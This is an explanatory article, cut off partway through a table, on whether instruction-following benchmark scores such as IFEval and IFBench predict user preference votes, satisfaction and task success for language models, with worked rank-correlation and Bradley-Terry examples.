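# Do instruction-following benchmark scores predict real user experience with language models?

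## What do instruction-following benchmarks measure, and what is user experience?

Instruction-following benchmarks are standard tests of whether a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, obeys the stated requirements in a prompt, such as a word limit, a format, or a word that must appear. They measure only one part of usefulness, which researchers chose largely because a computer can check it easily. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and buyers often read them as a sign of how useful the model will be. How closely instruction following tracks the experience of real users is an empirical question.

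Suppose a tenant types: "Write an email asking my landlord to repair the heating. Keep it under 100 words, mention that it failed on 3 March, and sound friendly." The task is to write an email asking for a repair, and the constraints are the conditions the email must meet. The word limit and the date are verifiable constraints, because a short program can count words and search for "3 March" without judging meaning. Assessing friendliness takes judgment, and so does assessing response quality, which is how well the email answers the request, apart from the constraints. For example, a good email tells the landlord what is broken and what the tenant wants done.

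### How IFEval turns responses into a score

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It tests only constraints that a program can check, because human graders are slow and expensive and a grading model's mistakes would distort the scores. It leaves out instructions such as "write with a funny tone", since careful readers could disagree about whether a response follows them. Some of its 25 types of constraint set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid keywords, fix the language, ban capital letters or commas, ask for a title or a given number of bullet points, or specify the closing phrase.

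They built each prompt by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task, such as writing an essay. Random constraints can contradict each other (five paragraphs in under 20 words), so they used a language model, given a few examples, to find illogical prompts, and removed those. They then had a model reword the remaining prompts so that a high score would not merely reflect familiarity with one phrasing. Finally, they read and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), which used the complete set to compare training methods, counts 834 constraints, or about 1.5 per prompt.

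One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program counts the words in the answer but does not check whether the builder's name is correct.

For each constraint the program returns true or false, and there are two ways to add up the results:

- Prompt-level accuracy = prompts on which the response meets every constraint ÷ all prompts
- Instruction-level accuracy = constraints met ÷ all constraints

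Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an instruction, which is where the term "instruction level" comes from. A response that meets two of three constraints gets no credit at the prompt level and two thirds of the credit at the instruction level.

Either figure can use strict or loose grading. Under strict grading, the program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, which produces some unfair failures. For example, a model that must end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then break the match. Under loose grading, the program also checks copies of the response with the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line (often "Hope it helps."), or any combination of these deleted. This gives eight versions, including the original, and the constraint counts as met if any version passes.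 Loose accuracy can therefore never be lower than strict accuracy. It can be too generous, since a response that exceeds its word limit may fit once the first line is deleted, so Zhou and colleagues treat it as a complement to strict accuracy.

Three invented prompts, each with a short response, are enough to pull the four numbers apart.

| Request and constraints | Response | Met, strict | Met, loose |
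| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell a neighbour a parcel has come; no commas; at most 12 words | Your parcel arrived this morning and it is in my hall. | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Suggest a dinner; all lowercase; end with "enjoy your meal" | try lentil soup with bread. \*\*enjoy your meal\*\* | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Name some fruit; exactly three bullet points; no commas; include "mango" | \* apple<br>\* pear<br>\* plum | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

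The dinner suggestion fails strict grading because it ends in asterisks, but passes loose grading because the program deletes them. The third response fails both because it doesn't mention a mango, and the program's edits can't add one. Strict grading gives a prompt-level accuracy of 1 of 3 (33.3%) and an instruction-level accuracy of 5 of 7 (71.4%). Loose grading raises these to 2 of 3 (66.7%) and 6 of 7 (85.7%).

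Real results show the same pattern with smaller gaps. In the original 2023 tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strictest of the four measures and 85.4% on the most lenient, while Google's small PaLM 2 model scored 43.1% and 59.1%. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, lists scores from 72.6% to 84.1% for a more recent seven-billion-parameter model.

Identical responses can produce IFEval scores ten points apart because publishers report different measures. For its Nova Premier model, Amazon reported loose instruction-level accuracy, which gave the highest figure in all of the cases above. *FusionEval* (2026), a benchmark for methods of merging models, uses strict prompt-level accuracy, which gave the lowest. The version of IFEval in Inspect Evals, an open-source evaluation library, averages all four measures, which would give the invented responses 64.3%.

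### New constraints and new graders

Later benchmarks changed either the constraints or the grader. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. They built IFBench, which still checks responses with a program but has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They attached the constraints to messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and human annotators confirmed that each pairing made sense. Other benchmarks use a judge model, a language model that grades other models' responses. FollowBench, for example, covers constraints on style, situation and content as well as format. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses it for cases that code cannot check.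 Some benchmarks also give the judge model a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met.

An instruction-following score depends heavily on which constraints are tested, so it means little without a list of them. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) ran 256 models on 20 new prompts and checked the responses with programs. The models passed 43.7% of the time overall, but the pass rate was 2.7% on a chain of text manipulations and 80.1% on the easiest prompt.

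### What current models score

Qwen, Alibaba's model-building group, published IFEval and IFBench results side by side on the model cards (the documents that accompany a release) for Qwen3.5-27B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Together the two cards cover eleven models.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 93.9 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 93.4 | 76.1 |
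| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 91.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 88.9 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 88.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 87.8 | 51.7 |

The eleven models' scores span 7.2 points on IFEval and 25 on IFBench. Three models tie at 88.9 on IFEval but differ by up to 17.5 points on IFBench. Chance could produce much of the remaining order on IFEval, because a prompt-level score near 90% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A gap of one or two points is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between models. IFEval can still distinguish a poor model from a good one, and probably the top of this table from the bottom, but it no longer separates the models in the lower half.

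Some developers now report IFBench instead of IFEval. The August 2026 model card for Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has an IFBench score but no IFEval score. Others still publish both, as *Apertus 1.5* (2026) does for its family of open models.

Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench when Pyatkin and colleagues introduced it in 2025. A year later, scores around 80% were common. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (July 2026) lists ten models, with scores from 54.3% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 82.2% for the lab's own Inkling-Small. NVIDIA reports 82% for its Nemotron 3 Ultra, 78% for the largest Qwen3.5 and 74% for Kimi K2.6. Grok 4.3 leads the independent leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Scores are starting to bunch at the top, as they did on IFEval. Six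 of the ten models on the Inkling-Small card scored between 78.6% and 82.2%, and with only 300 prompts the standard error at that level is about 2.3 points.

Small score differences are also hard to interpret when test setups differ. Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* raises this problem for the larger Inkling model, because several of the comparison figures published with it came from external reports. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) addresses the problem by running every compared model under the same evaluation settings.

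Models also rank differently on IFBench than on other tests. On the Inkling-Small card, GPT-5.6 Luna comes eighth of the ten models on IFBench, with 67.3%, but leads most of the other rows. It solves 93.0% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, against 80.2% for the runner-up. On the Qwen3.8-27B card, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 62.5% on IFBench, 17 points behind Qwen3.8-27B, but beats it on both expert-level science and reasoning tests. Someone who chose a model by its IFBench score would pass over both Luna and Opus, and whether that would be a mistake depends on users' experience with the models.

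### Four measures of user experience

User experience here means what people get from using a model, and researchers have four main ways to measure it.

A preference vote is a person's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then, until 2026, LMArena, collects these votes from the public, and developers also pay for them. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that professional raters preferred the company's new model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks. The company says it gathers such data to find out whether better benchmark results lead to better experiences for users, so it evidently does not assume that they do.

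A satisfaction rating is a score that a person gives to a single response or conversation, such as a thumbs-up or four stars out of five. Because the person isn't comparing it with an alternative, the rating depends on what they expected.

Task success is whether people achieve what they set out to do. Measuring it requires checking the outcome as well as the text. Some benchmarks try to approximate it. For example, FrontierCode, which Artificial Analysis runs, grades a software change by whether the project's maintainers would accept it.

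Continued use is whether people come back, how often, and for how long. It measures behaviour rather than opinion, but it is also affected by price, habit and an employer's choice of supplier.

The four measures can disagree about a single email. Say model A writes the tenant a warm, graceful message, and model B writes a plainer one that adds "please confirm a repair date by Friday". Both stay under 100 words and mention 3 March, so a program that checks those requirements scores them equally. The tenant would prefer A's message when comparing the two, but would give either one four stars if shown it alone. The landlord would put A's message aside and answer B's, so B wins on task success. A month later the tenant still uses A because it came free with the phone, so A wins on continued use.

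### What it means to predict

"Predict" can mean three things here. For a buyer, it means that users will tend to be better off with the model that has the higher benchmark score. A developer cares more about forecasting how much users will gain from a new version. For example, IFBench scores rose from 69.1% for Qwen3.6-27B to 79.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, and the developer would want to predict how much of that ten-point rise users will notice. The narrowest claim is that, of two answers to the same prompt, the one that meets more constraints is usually the one the person finds better.

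Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Models from well-funded developers tend to be good at many things at once, so a benchmark could rank models much as users do even if users did not care about constraint satisfaction (the share of constraints that a model meets). In that case, a developer who trained a model specifically to meet more constraints would raise its score without improving users' experience. Conversely, meeting a word limit might reliably make an email better, even if differences in knowledge or tone decide which model people prefer overall.

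Studies of how well benchmarks order models usually report a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree. Identical orderings give 1, exactly reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated ones give values around 0. The usual version is Spearman's. For each model, take the difference *d* between its two ranks, square it, add up the squares, and with *n* models compute

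ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose a benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and users rank them B, A, C, E, D. Four models are one place out and C is in the same place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Now suppose users agree with the benchmark about the order of B, C, D and E but put A last. A is four places out and the others are one place out each, so the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ is 0. If users had also put A first, ρ would have been 1, so disagreement about a single model can take the correlation from 1 to 0. Five models are also too few for much confidence in a high value. Eight of their 120 possible orders give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so a benchmark unrelated to users' rankings would reach 0.8 by chance about one time in fifteen.

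Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it is sensitive to which models a study includes. For example, the rank correlation between IFEval and IFBench is 0.77 across the eleven models on the two Qwen3.5 cards. Most of that correlation comes from the five Qwen3.5 and GPT-5 models at the top, which do well on both benchmarks. Among the other six, whose IFEval scores all lie between 87.8 and 89.8, the correlation is below 0.1.

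## Do people prefer the models that score higher?

People tend to prefer models with higher IFEval scores when the models compared range from weak to strong. Among models that are all fairly good, the scores predict people's votes much less well. The strong overall correlation doesn't show that people prefer a model because it meets constraints, since generally better models tend to do well both with voters and on benchmarks.

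### IFEval and Chatbot Arena votes

The best evidence comes from *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, in which Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) mainly studied whether models that are good at judging responses also write responses that people like. For a ranking by real people, they used the Chatbot Arena leaderboard from 18 April 2025. They picked 23 models, from Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 up to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared their order on the leaderboard with their order on several benchmarks, including IFEval.

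They used the style-controlled leaderboard, which adjusts the ratings statistically for the length and formatting of responses, because voters tend to favour long and heavily formatted ones. These are the rank correlations they found for some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | How it grades a model | Rank correlation with votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, loose | A program checks constraints | 0.919 |
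| Arena-Hard | A judge model compares responses to 500 difficult user prompts | 0.905 |
| IFEval, strict | A program checks constraints | 0.880 |
| MixEval | Answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions are compared with known answers | 0.816 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | A judge model compares responses to 805 prompts, with an adjustment for length | 0.746 |

Loose IFEval had the highest correlation of any single benchmark in the study, which is remarkable for a test of word counts and bullet points. It was also free to run, whereas the judge model for Arena-Hard cost about $20 for each model tested. (Averaging IFEval's ranking with Arena-Hard's raised the correlation further, while averaging it with MixEval's lowered it.)

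Loose IFEval's lead over Arena-Hard means little. With 23 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.919 runs from roughly 0.81 to 0.97, and the order reverses on the leaderboard without style control, where Arena-Hard's correlation rises to 0.936 and loose IFEval's falls to 0.893. One possible reason is that judge models share some of the voters' preference for length and formatting, which doesn't affect a program that checks a word limit.

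### Why the correlation is weaker among strong models

Buyers usually choose among several good models, and rarely between Gemini 2.0 Flash and a two-billion-parameter model, so the correlation that matters to them is the one among good models. Liu and colleagues did not publish that correlation, but their table of scores has enough data to calculate it.

The next table shows the ten models that voters ranked highest, with each model ranked from 1 to 10 by votes and by IFEval score. Tied models share the average of their ranks, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

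| Model | Place on Arena | IFEval score | Rank by votes | Rank by IFEval | *d*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 91.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 90.7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 17 | 87.8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 87.2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 | 89.3 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 92.2 | 6.5 | 1 | 30.25 |
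| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 84.3 | 6.5 | 9 | 6.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38 | 83.8 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 89.3 | 9 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51 | 87.3 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 97, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 97 ÷ 990 = 0.41. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for almost a third of the total. It has the highest IFEval score of all 23 models, yet it ties on the leaderboard with GPT-4o mini, whose IFEval score is eight points lower.

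The same calculation for the other thirteen models gives a very different result.

| Model | Place on Arena | IFEval score | Rank by votes | Rank by IFEval | *d*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 87.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58 | 81.7 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65 | 84.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71 | 80.0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 73 | 83.5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
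| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 75.4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 92 | 61.8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 | 77.1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 72.5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 103 | 79.6 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 104 | 56.5 | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 110 | 60.8 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 119 | 61.7 | 13 | 11 | 4 |

Here the squared differences add up to 48, and ρ = 1 − 6 × 48 ÷ 2,184 = 0.87. (Over all 23 models, the scores in the two tables give 0.90, which lies between the published figures for strict and loose grading.)

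Both results are uncertain because the groups are small. The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8 for the top ten models, and from about 0.6 to 0.96 for the other thirteen. The top ten result is therefore consistent with either no relationship or a strong one. The two intervals overlap, so chance may explain part of the gap between 0.41 and 0.87.

There is good reason to expect a gap, however, because IFEval scores in the top ten span only 8.4 points, compared with 31.4 among the other thirteen. Votes also depend on many things besides constraint satisfaction, such as knowledge and tone. These seldom reverse the order of two models that differ by 30 points on IFEval, but they easily can when the difference is two points. A correlation shrinks when a sample covers only a narrow part of the scale, even if the underlying relationship stays the same, an effect statisticians call restriction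 of range.

A standard formula estimates how much it should shrink. If *r* is the correlation in the full group and *u* is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrow group divided by that in the full group, the expected correlation in the narrow group is

*r*′ = *ur* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

The standard deviation of the IFEval scores is 10.7 points across all 23 models and 2.8 points in the top ten, so *u* is 0.26. With *r* at 0.90, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.48 in the top ten. It predicts about 0.9 for the other thirteen, whose scores are spread almost as widely as the full group's. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship and is meant for correlations between scores, not ranks. But they are close to the actual correlations of 0.41 and 0.87, and the narrow spread of scores in the top ten is enough to explain most of the drop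 there.

If so, other benchmarks should also do badly among the top ten, and they do. Here are the same four benchmarks, with the right-hand column worked out from the published scores:

| Benchmark | All 23 models | Top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (loose for the 23) | 0.919 | 0.41 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.34 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.49 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.17 |

With ten models, a correlation must be above about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance. None of the four benchmarks reaches that level, and MixEval, which ranked third across the full group, ranks first here. These figures can't establish which benchmark is best for choosing among strong models, but they do show that a benchmark's correlation across a wide range of models is a poor guide to how it will perform across a narrow one.

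Even this top ten was some way below the best models of its day, as its highest-ranked model was only tenth on the leaderboard. In a related finding, every benchmark of this kind that Liu and colleagues tested correlated less with votes than its developers had reported at release. They thought this was probably because their own sample contained stronger models. Current models score even closer together on IFEval, where the eleven on the Qwen3.5 cards span 7.2 points.

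The votes can lose predictive value in the same way. Arena publishes a separate rating for instruction following, and *GISTBench* (2026) compared it with a test of how well models infer people's interests from evidence. The rank correlation was 0.55 over eight models, but −0.1 among the six rated above 1,200. Two weak models at the bottom of both rankings had produced the overall correlation. This comparison doesn't involve IFEval, but it shows that once models are past a basic level, a higher rating for following instructions need not mean better performance on another task.

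### A judge model does not remove the problem

A program that counts words cannot tell strong models apart. A judge model reads the whole response, but a 2026 study suggests that using one helps less than the high correlations in older papers imply.

Arena-Hard and similar benchmarks have an LLM judge compare each model's responses only with those of one fixed model, the anchor, because comparing every pair of models would take too many judgments. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tried 22 models as the anchor, including o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They then compared the ranking each anchor produced with Arena ratings from September 2025.

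They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. Tau is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau averaged 0.48, which means the judge and the voters agreed on about 74% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same data. A tau of 0.48 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of roughly 0.67, well below the 0.905 that Liu and colleagues found for the earlier version of Arena-Hard. The two studies used different prompts, judges and models. The newer study includes no model as weak as Gemma 2 2B or Tulu 2, so it lacks the easy comparisons between weak and strong models.

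Tau depended a good deal on the anchor. It was 0.58 with Qwen3 32B and 0.32 with o3. The strongest model in the set, o3 beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't help rank the models that lost. But a better anchor would not have solved the problem. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the same judge compare every pair of models directly, tau was still only 0.495. With four other judges, tau averaged over the anchors was between 0.34 and 0.51.

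Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, which is also too few to tell closely matched models apart. The researchers calculated that a study needs 617 comparisons with a winner to detect that one model wins 55% of them. Many prompts produce ties, so reaching 617 takes between about 1,000 and 1,400 prompts.

### Do people vote for constraint satisfaction or for general capability?

IFEval scores could correlate strongly with votes even if voters didn't care about word limits or formats, because strong developers' models tend to be good at most things. General capability would then raise both the scores and the votes.

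AlignEval, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built for their own study, tests how well a model judges other models' responses. The model reads two responses and picks the better one, and its score depends on how often it agrees with a strong judge model. The two versions of the test had rank correlations of 0.856 and 0.885 with Arena votes, about the same as strict IFEval's 0.880. Arena users don't vote on how well a model judges, so the correlations are probably high because good judges are good models generally. The same could be true of models that are good at meeting constraints.

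MixEval makes a similar point with 0.816, since it mostly tests whether a model knows the answer. It also offers a rough way to check how much of IFEval's correlation general capability can explain. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things agree once a third has been taken into account:

partial ρ = (ρ₁₂ − ρ₁₃ρ₂₃) ÷ √((1 − ρ₁₃²)(1 − ρ₂₃²))

Across the published scores of 23 models, the correlation is 0.90 between votes and IFEval, 0.81 between votes and MixEval, and 0.81 between the two benchmarks. Controlling for MixEval, the partial correlation between votes and IFEval is 0.71, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.87.

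So IFEval seems to contain information about votes that MixEval lacks. This is some evidence against the simplest general-capability explanation, that both benchmarks only measure how much a model knows. It is weaker evidence that voters reward models for satisfying constraints. MixEval is an imperfect measure of capability and could miss skills such as careful reading or fluent writing, which might independently raise IFEval scores and win votes.

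Other research has found that human preferences correlate with scores on a wide range of benchmarks, as one would expect if general capability explained most of the relationship. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested four of Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They paid people to compare each model's responses with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. At least three people rated each of 11,291 single-turn comparisons and 2,081 longer conversations. The researchers then correlated the ratings with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, reading and coding.

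Most of the correlations were strong and positive, but ratings on safety prompts, and on prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful responses, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for open question answering and for language assistance had little relationship with most benchmarks. Language assistance is the category closest to the tenant's email, and one of its prompts asks the model to make a complaint about parking sound friendlier.

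IFEval was not among the 160 benchmarks, so the study provides no direct evidence about it. The closest benchmark was Resisting Correction, in which a model must follow an instruction that goes against its usual behavior, such as to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes. It had one of the highest average correlations with human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that users value this ability.

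But comparing four models from one family can't show much about why people prefer one model over another. The Llama 2 models were built in much the same way and differ mainly in size, so anything that improves with size will correlate with anything else that does. Four models can also be ranked in only 24 ways, so if the 160 benchmarks were unrelated to human preferences and to each other, about seven would match any given human ranking perfectly by chance.

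The same limit affects the study's finding that three underlying factors, led by one for general ability, account for the whole pattern of correlations. With four models, there can never be more than three such factors. The researchers warn against reading too much into predictions from so small a sample. Their results do support the conclusion that bigger Llama 2 models did better on most benchmarks and that people mostly liked them more.

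### IFBench and votes in 2026

A fairer test would compare models that started with the same capability, and an experiment from autumn 2026 comes fairly close. It is also the closest thing to a recent test comparing IFBench scores with human votes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same NVIDIA base model, not yet trained to hold a conversation, and six days to turn it into a useful assistant. Each agent ran on a different frontier model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Grok 4.7, and chose its own data and training methods.

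The researchers ran the ten finished assistants on 20 benchmarks, including IFBench. They also had visitors at a research conference and online ask a question, read two anonymous responses and vote between them. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it, and then the researchers repeated the benchmarks and the voting. The ratings are based on 795 votes from the first stage and 1,096 from the second.

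Huang and colleagues give correlations with votes for many of the benchmarks, though they do not discuss IFBench's. Their tables of scores and ratings are enough to calculate it. WildBench, a benchmark that uses a judge model, is a useful comparison:

| Benchmark | Stage 1, votes without style control | Stage 1, style-controlled | Stage 2, style-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildBench | 0.95 (published) | 0.88 | 0.79 (published) |
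| IFBench | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Models with higher IFBench scores did somewhat better with voters, but this could be due to chance. The correlation was positive in every comparison but always below the 0.65 needed for statistical significance with ten models.

This was a hard test for IFBench because the ten assistants barely differed on it. Their first-stage scores ranged from 21.3% to 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. On 300 prompts, a score near 25% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so chance alone could produce a spread that wide. Comparisons between the assistants are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because they all faced the same prompts. The scores are low partly because the assistants mostly answered without long reasoning. NVIDIA's own version of the model scored 33.3% with reasoning off and 74.7% with it on.

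The second-stage result depended heavily on one assistant. The assistant that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained fell from 25.0% to 16.3% on IFBench, the lowest score of the ten, but came second in the style-controlled ratings. Without it, the correlation among the other nine would be 0.90 instead of 0.49, though dropping a model after seeing the results is not a valid way to estimate a correlation. On a science test, 1,435 of that assistant's 1,584 responses lacked the final "Answer:" line that the grading program looks for, up from 80 in the first stage. Leaving out that line ruins an automatic score, but a person who asked an ordinary question would have no reason to want it.

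WildBench's much higher correlation is consistent with older results. The benchmark consists of 1,024 difficult tasks that real people had given to chatbots (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *WildBench*). For each task, the judge model gets a checklist of five to ten questions. One task asks for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words about a G20 summit, and its checklist covers the word count, the style, and whether the essay is clear and logically organised. The score therefore combines constraint satisfaction and response quality.

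Lin and colleagues compared their scores with Arena ratings for top-ranking models. They reported Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of their order, of 0.98 for a version that compares pairs of responses and 0.95 for one that grades each response alone. Arena-Hard reached 0.91 in the same comparison. Two years later, a separate team found a similarly close match with new models and new voters, which matters because developers often report flattering figures for their own benchmarks.

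The results fit the view that voters care about the whole response and that a test of constraints alone measures only part of what they value. But some of WildBench's advantage could have other causes. It has more than three times as many prompts as IFBench and grades each response on a ten-point scale, so its scores are less noisy. A judge model may also give higher grades to long responses, which people tend to prefer too. Adjusting for style lowered WildBench's first-stage correlation from 0.95 to 0.88, although it lowered IFBench's by more.

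The two stages also provide evidence on whether developers who raise a model's score make people like it more. Because NVIDIA's assistant took part in both rounds of voting, Huang and colleagues could measure how far each of the ten assistants had moved relative to it. Across the assistants, the change in style-controlled rating had a correlation of −0.19 with the change in overall benchmark performance and −0.17 with the change in IFBench score alone. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

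The individual cases vary widely. The assistant that Grok 4.7 trained gained the most on IFBench, from 24.3% to 28.7%, and its rating rose by 10 points relative to NVIDIA's. The one that Step 5 Preview trained lost 0.3 percentage points on IFBench but gained 98 rating points, enough to win about 64% of the time against a previously equal opponent. The experiment shows that an assistant can become much more popular without a large, real improvement in constraint satisfaction. It can't rule out that such an improvement would also win votes, because most of the changes on IFBench were small enough to be noise.

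## Do votes and ratings capture what people get from a model?

Votes and ratings record which responses people like when they read them. They are weaker evidence of whether a model helps people reach the right answer or finish a task. In one experiment, programmers' preferences were unrelated to their performance. So a benchmark that predicts votes, as IFEval does across a wide range of models, predicts only part of user experience.

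### How votes become a ranking

Arena can't simply count wins, because a model that faced weak opponents would look better than it is. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a positive number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. If B's strength is set to 1, A's must be 1.5, because 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 0.6, and C's must be 1/3, because 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The method then predicts that A would beat C about 82% of the time, even though no votes compared them directly. A tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points on the leaderboard, so if B has 1,200 points, A has 1,270 and C has 1,009. With many models, no set of strengths fits every result exactly, so the software picks the strengths that make the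 actual votes most likely.

A is 70 points ahead of B in this example, yet 40% of voters preferred B. A buyer can't tell from a single rating whether those voters had different needs or just different tastes. The prediction for A against C could also be wrong if A beat B mainly on coding questions and B beat C mainly on poems.

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced style control to adjust the ratings for length and formatting. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, it adds terms for style to the usual calculation:

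log-odds that A wins = β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

Each β is the logarithm of a model's strength. Each *z* is the difference between the two responses in one feature (length, headers, lists or bold text), and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. For length, LMSYS first divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum. Twenty extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) therefore give 0.33 when the responses have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS then puts all the features on a common scale and estimates the βs and γs together.

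Length mattered far more than formatting. Its weight was 0.249, while the weights of the three formatting features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models were otherwise equal, the one that scored one unit higher on the length scale would win about 56% of votes, equivalent to a 43-point rating lead. When the ranking controlled for style, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

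The adjustment can remove credit for real quality along with credit for padding. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes the answer both longer and better. The calculation also treats length the same way whatever the user asked for. If the tenant asks for an email of under 100 words and votes against a 160-word one because it breaks that limit, the formula has no term for the broken limit.

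Researchers keep finding other influences on votes. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena corrected for two more influences in votes from a new format that interrupts an ordinary chat with a comparison. Voters favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

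### Why people vote as they do

Few voters seem to choose a response mainly because it followed instructions. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to infer the likely reasons for each of 18,319 Arena votes, allowing several reasons per vote.

| Inferred reason | Share of votes |
| --- | --- |
| Clarity | 48.2% |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% |
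| Accuracy | 28.5% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% |
| Relevance | 15.1% |
| Follows instructions | 2.7% |

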